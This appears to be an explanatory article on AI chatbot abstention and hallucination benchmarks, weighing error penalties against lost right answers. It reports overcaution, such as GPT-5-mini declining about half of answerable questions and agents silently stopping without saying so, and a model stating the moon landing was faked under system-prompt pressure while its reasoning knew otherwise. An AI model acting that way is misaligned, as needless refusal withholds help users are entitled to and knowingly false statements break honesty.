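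Errors in a test's answer key distort scores more when the test penalizes wrong answers. If 3% of the key is wrong, as in SimpleQA, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97 − 3L per 100 questions, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. It scores 94 with a penalty of 1 and 70 with a penalty of 9. With a penalty above about 32, it would score below zero, which is what a model that always abstains would get. A test therefore can't measure caution at confidence thresholds higher than the accuracy of its answer key.

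Bad questions may be more common among those that models get wrong, because a model is more likely to be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. When making SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong. In any hallucination rate, some of the answers counted as hallucinations will therefore be correct.

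The original SimpleQA also has many similar questions. 119 of them are about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and nearly a third of all its questions require a date. Accepting a reasonable range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

### When any answer counts as a fabrication

Some tests treat abstention as the only right response. Hintsanen's test without supporting text counted even correct answers as hallucinations. Without an instruction to abstain or a gate, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo answered every question, so their hallucination rate was 100%. The test measures whether a system obeys a rule against answering without a source, which matters in some products, but it does not measure how often the system's answers are false.

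The opposite problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks, including some where the agent should not act. In 17.8% of the runs on those tasks, the agent took no critical action but never said that it was declining. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because an agent that silently stops leaves the user with nothing to act on. Giving them half credit barely changed the ranking, but full credit changed it considerably and raised Kimi K2.5's main score by 24.1 points.

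## How well do current models abstain, and what does it cost users?

The best models of late 2026 give far fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions than the best models of 2025, but they differ widely in how often they decline to answer. A model that declines more questions usually also withholds more right answers. A model may be good at declining when it lacks a fact but bad at declining when the question is faulty, so the two abilities need separate tests.

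### Questions that nobody could answer

A dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks a chatbot how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. Researchers at Meta use this example in *AbstentionBench*, which tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They took 17 of the datasets from earlier work and made the other three by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. A model should abstain for one of six reasons:

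- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal views or experience.
- The accompanying text leaves out a necessary detail.
- It is unclear what the user wants to know.

Asking for missing information, such as a dog's weight, counts as an abstention, and so does a partial answer that points out the gap. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset.

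Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Average recall was almost the same for the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o was close to much smaller open models. Factual knowledge improves with size, but noticing that a question leaves something out probably depends less on how many facts a model has stored.

The researchers compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science problems, which such training concentrates on. When they let one of the models, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. Two pairs of models are a small basis for a general claim, though, and varying the reasoning effort of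 OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped both kinds of model, without causing many more wrong abstentions. The paper concludes that models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty", but these two results suggest that part of the problem is how models are told to respond, since a prompt could hardly have helped models that had no ability to recognise when to abstain.

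Small differences between models mean little here, because the language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested are also old. Newer ones did well on the missing figures in Dilmegani's test and on NPR's question about the shelled monastery, but neither test covers vague or subjective questions.

### Hard questions with known answers

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have an answer, so it tests whether a model declines when it lacks a particular fact. Jackson and colleagues reported at its launch in November 2025 that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score (right minus wrong), followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, but all three scored only slightly above zero.

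OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they got more questions right, while Claude did well because it declined more often. Anthropic's models had the three lowest AA hallucination rates. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, which appears in the announcement as 28% in one place and 26% in another. Claude Opus 4.1's rate was 48%.

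By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33. Doroshenko's newsletter ranked Claude Opus 4.7 second among 367 entries, with 26.17. In June, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both net score and accuracy but only 15th on the AA hallucination rate. Anthropic's earlier lead had come from declining to answer, but Fable 5 led because it answered more questions correctly.

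Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions (79 − 67) and abstained or was partly right on the other 9%, so its AA hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%.

These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Artificial Analysis has since cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer separated models, then added new questions and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the rise in the top score from 33 to 67.

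Publishing questions creates another risk, since developers could train on them. When version 1.1 launched in October, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. That is reassuring about those models, but later ones may have trained on the new public questions.

### Two leaders with different policies

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest AA hallucination rate in December, at about 4%. It therefore got at most about 4% of all questions wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share.

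The leaderboard's summary doesn't give Gemini's accuracy, but one can work out a limit. The top three net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64. If Gemini scored no more than that, it got at most about 65% of the questions right and abstained or was partly right on at least a third. The table includes this upper limit and a lower accuracy for illustration:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
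|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% right | 65% | 1.4% | 33.6% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 50% right | 50% | 2% | 48% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers almost every question and is wrong about one time in eight, while Gemini answers fewer questions and is rarely wrong. The better choice depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point, Fable 5.2 scores higher as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 1.3 points, assuming Gemini gets 65% of all questions right. If Gemini gets only 50% right, that threshold rises to about 2.9 points.

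Because the two models differ in coverage, the figures don't show which is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

A low AA hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B ranked third, with 8%, although judging by its name it has a tiny fraction of a leading model's parameters. It presumably declines most of the questions.

### What Anthropic's system card adds

Developers publish some abstention results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The same is true of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

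Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 57. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error. Since the two percentages can't add up to more than 100%, at most 21.5% of its answers were wrong. Mythos 5.1's card came out before version 1.1 of the benchmark, so its score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 67.

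An almost unchanged net score means right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount. If the two models had learned the same facts, the newer one's extra answers were right only about half the time. At a penalty of one point per error, such answers add nothing to the score on average, and at any higher penalty they lower it.

Results for other kinds of false output were mixed. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 misstated the contents of files and earlier messages much less than previous models did. But it did worse than other recent Claude models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. For example, it was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt steered it towards that claim, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false. A confidence threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the false statement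 doesn't result from uncertainty.

### Right answers lost to abstention

AA-Omniscience uses short answers, while *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer ones. Its software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts models for an overview of around 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The researchers tested 25 models in ten rounds, putting 150 new questions to each model in every round.

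A first check compares each reply with the subject's description in Wikipedia. If the two are too different, the reply counts as a fabrication about the whole subject. The paper reports fabrications as a share of attempted answers, so the table converts most of them into shares of all questions:

| Model | Matched the subject | Fabricated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
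| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.1% | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.5% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 6.6% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 7.4% | 10.1% |

Gemma and Llama matched the subject equally often, but Llama fabricated about half as much because it declined nearly a third of the questions. Robertson and colleagues infer from the equal match rates that the two models have equally broad knowledge, but Llama may know somewhat more, since it might have answered some of the declined questions correctly. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can abstain often without giving fewer good answers than a similar model that hardly abstains.

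By contrast, of the two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini fabricated on 18 fewer questions in every 100 than GPT-4.1-mini, but also matched the subject on 32 fewer. On these figures, GPT-5-mini is the better choice only if a fabrication does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a good answer does good. Newer training data can't explain the gap, because both models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. But they differ in other ways, and the comparison gives only an approximate measure of what users lose when a model abstains.

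GPT-oss-20B abstained most often, declining 56% of the questions, yet about half of the answers it did give were fabricated.

In most of these comparisons, better knowledge helps users more than caution does. GPT-5 fabricated on 7.4% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 3.9%, but GPT-5 gave far more good answers. GPT-5-mini would be preferable only if a fabrication did more than about ten times as much harm as a good answer does good.

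The percentages make these comparisons look more precise than they are. The first check agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, and a reply can match a description but still get details wrong. A second check covers the three requested details, and about 40% of replies from the better models got one of them wrong. Most of what these replies contain is correct, so declining the whole question would be a poor remedy. Leaving out the doubtful detail would be better, but KGHaluBench counts an omitted detail as an error too.

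Robertson and colleagues suggest "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer tells the user where to find reliable information. This should lower the cost of declining. If such a reply is worth v points instead of zero, Chow's rule becomes

p > (L + v)/(1 + L)

where p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3 and a useful abstention worth 0.2 points, the threshold rises from 75% to 80%. A system that declines helpfully can therefore afford to decline more often. In the dog's case, it could explain that the dose is 5 mg times the weight in kilograms, and ask for the weight.

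### Missing caveats in everyday answers

Benchmarks tend to use obscure or difficult questions. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers tested leading chatbots on things people in the UK might really ask about, such as voter ID and asylum support. They put the same questions to the chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of them by hand.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the sensitive subjects. A short caveat could have prevented most of the errors. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and others presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

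Abstaining would prevent such errors, but users would lose useful information. Someone who asks about voting rules needs to know that they differ between England and Northern Ireland, and "I don't know" would withhold a mostly correct answer. The chatbot has to identify which part of its answer is uncertain, and a single confidence score for the whole reply can't show that.

Full Fact also found that some answers changed over time. A person who asks once sees no sign that the chatbot might have answered differently the day before.

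### Would users leave?

A company might object that if its chatbot often said it didn't know, people would switch to a competitor that always answers. The market has moved toward always answering before. By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits answered every prompt, although the spread of web search may be part of the reason.

The objection probably overestimates how often a well-designed chatbot would have to decline. Models are unsure about most questions in hard benchmarks, but many everyday questions are easy. Suppose a calibrated chatbot receives 100 questions and has a 98% chance of being right on each of 90 of them, but only a 40% chance on each of the other 10. If it answers everything, it gives about 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If it answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it still answers the 90 easy questions but declines the 10 hard ones, which loses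 about 4 right answers and prevents about 6 of the 8 errors.

These numbers are invented, and a real chatbot would do worse if its confidence were less reliable. GPT-5-mini's 50% abstention rate in KGHaluBench shows that a cautious model can decline far too often. People might reasonably prefer GPT-4.1-mini for learning about an unfamiliar painter, especially if they plan to check the details.

However, popularity with users is a poor guide to the right confidence threshold for answering. Users notice immediately when a chatbot says "I don't know", but they may never find out that a fluent answer was wrong. If a company judges its chatbot by ratings given right after each reply, it will count nearly all of the abstentions as failures and miss many of the errors. It could then choose a lower threshold than its users would want if they could see both the abstentions and the errors.

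A confidence threshold that depends on the stakes lets a chatbot treat these uses differently. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer about a film might lose 0.25, which puts the threshold at 20%. A wrong answer about a drug dose might lose 9, which puts it at 90%. At 60% confidence, the chatbot should therefore answer the film question, which gains 0.5 points on average, and decline the dose question, which would lose 3.

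Matching the threshold to the stakes is easiest in a product with a single purpose. A pharmacy chatbot can use a high threshold, and a quiz app can use a low one. In a general chatbot, the same question can have very different stakes. A student may ask about sesame for homework, while somebody else may ask because of an allergy. The system would have to infer the stakes from the conversation or ask about them. It would also need a reliable way to apply the threshold, such as an external gate, since thresholds stated in the prompt had little effect on the small models in Moon's experiments.

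### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's guidelines, called the Model Spec, rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this ranking because it scores abstentions and errors the same. But the ranking doesn't set how confident a model should be before answering. It is compatible with any penalty for errors above zero, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, a model with a 40% chance of being right should answer when the penalty is less than two-thirds of a point and abstain when it is more.

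Anthropic's rules put more weight on what the model should do before anyone has checked the answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three parts of honesty: asserting only what the model believes to be true, avoiding false impressions, and calibration, which includes expressing suitable uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model can apply this more easily than a ranking of outcomes, because it can't observe whether its answer is right. But the summary doesn't give a number for "low" either.

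Fable 5.2 may still follow such a rule despite its AA hallucination rate of 57%. Of its answers graded right or wrong, about 87% were right, so high confidence could have been reasonable for many of the wrong ones. Checking this would require knowing its confidence in each answer.

Benchmarks can supply the confidence threshold for answering that written rules leave out. A developer who trains for the AA-Omniscience net score should have a model answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. The overall Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests, creates a different incentive because it gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to one minus the AA hallucination rate.

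This gives developers some reward for abstention, which nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 did not. But the formula has a strange effect on very accurate models. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 90, which is close to Fable 5.2's results. These changes would affect its score on the index as follows:

| Change | Effect on the index |
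|---|---|
| 10 wrong answers become abstentions | +0.24 points |
| 10 wrong answers become right | +0.21 points |
| 10 abstentions become right answers | −0.04 points |

The last change lowers the score because the same 120 errors make up a larger share of the responses that weren't correct. A developer who trained only for this index would therefore have a reason to make such a model decline questions it could answer correctly.
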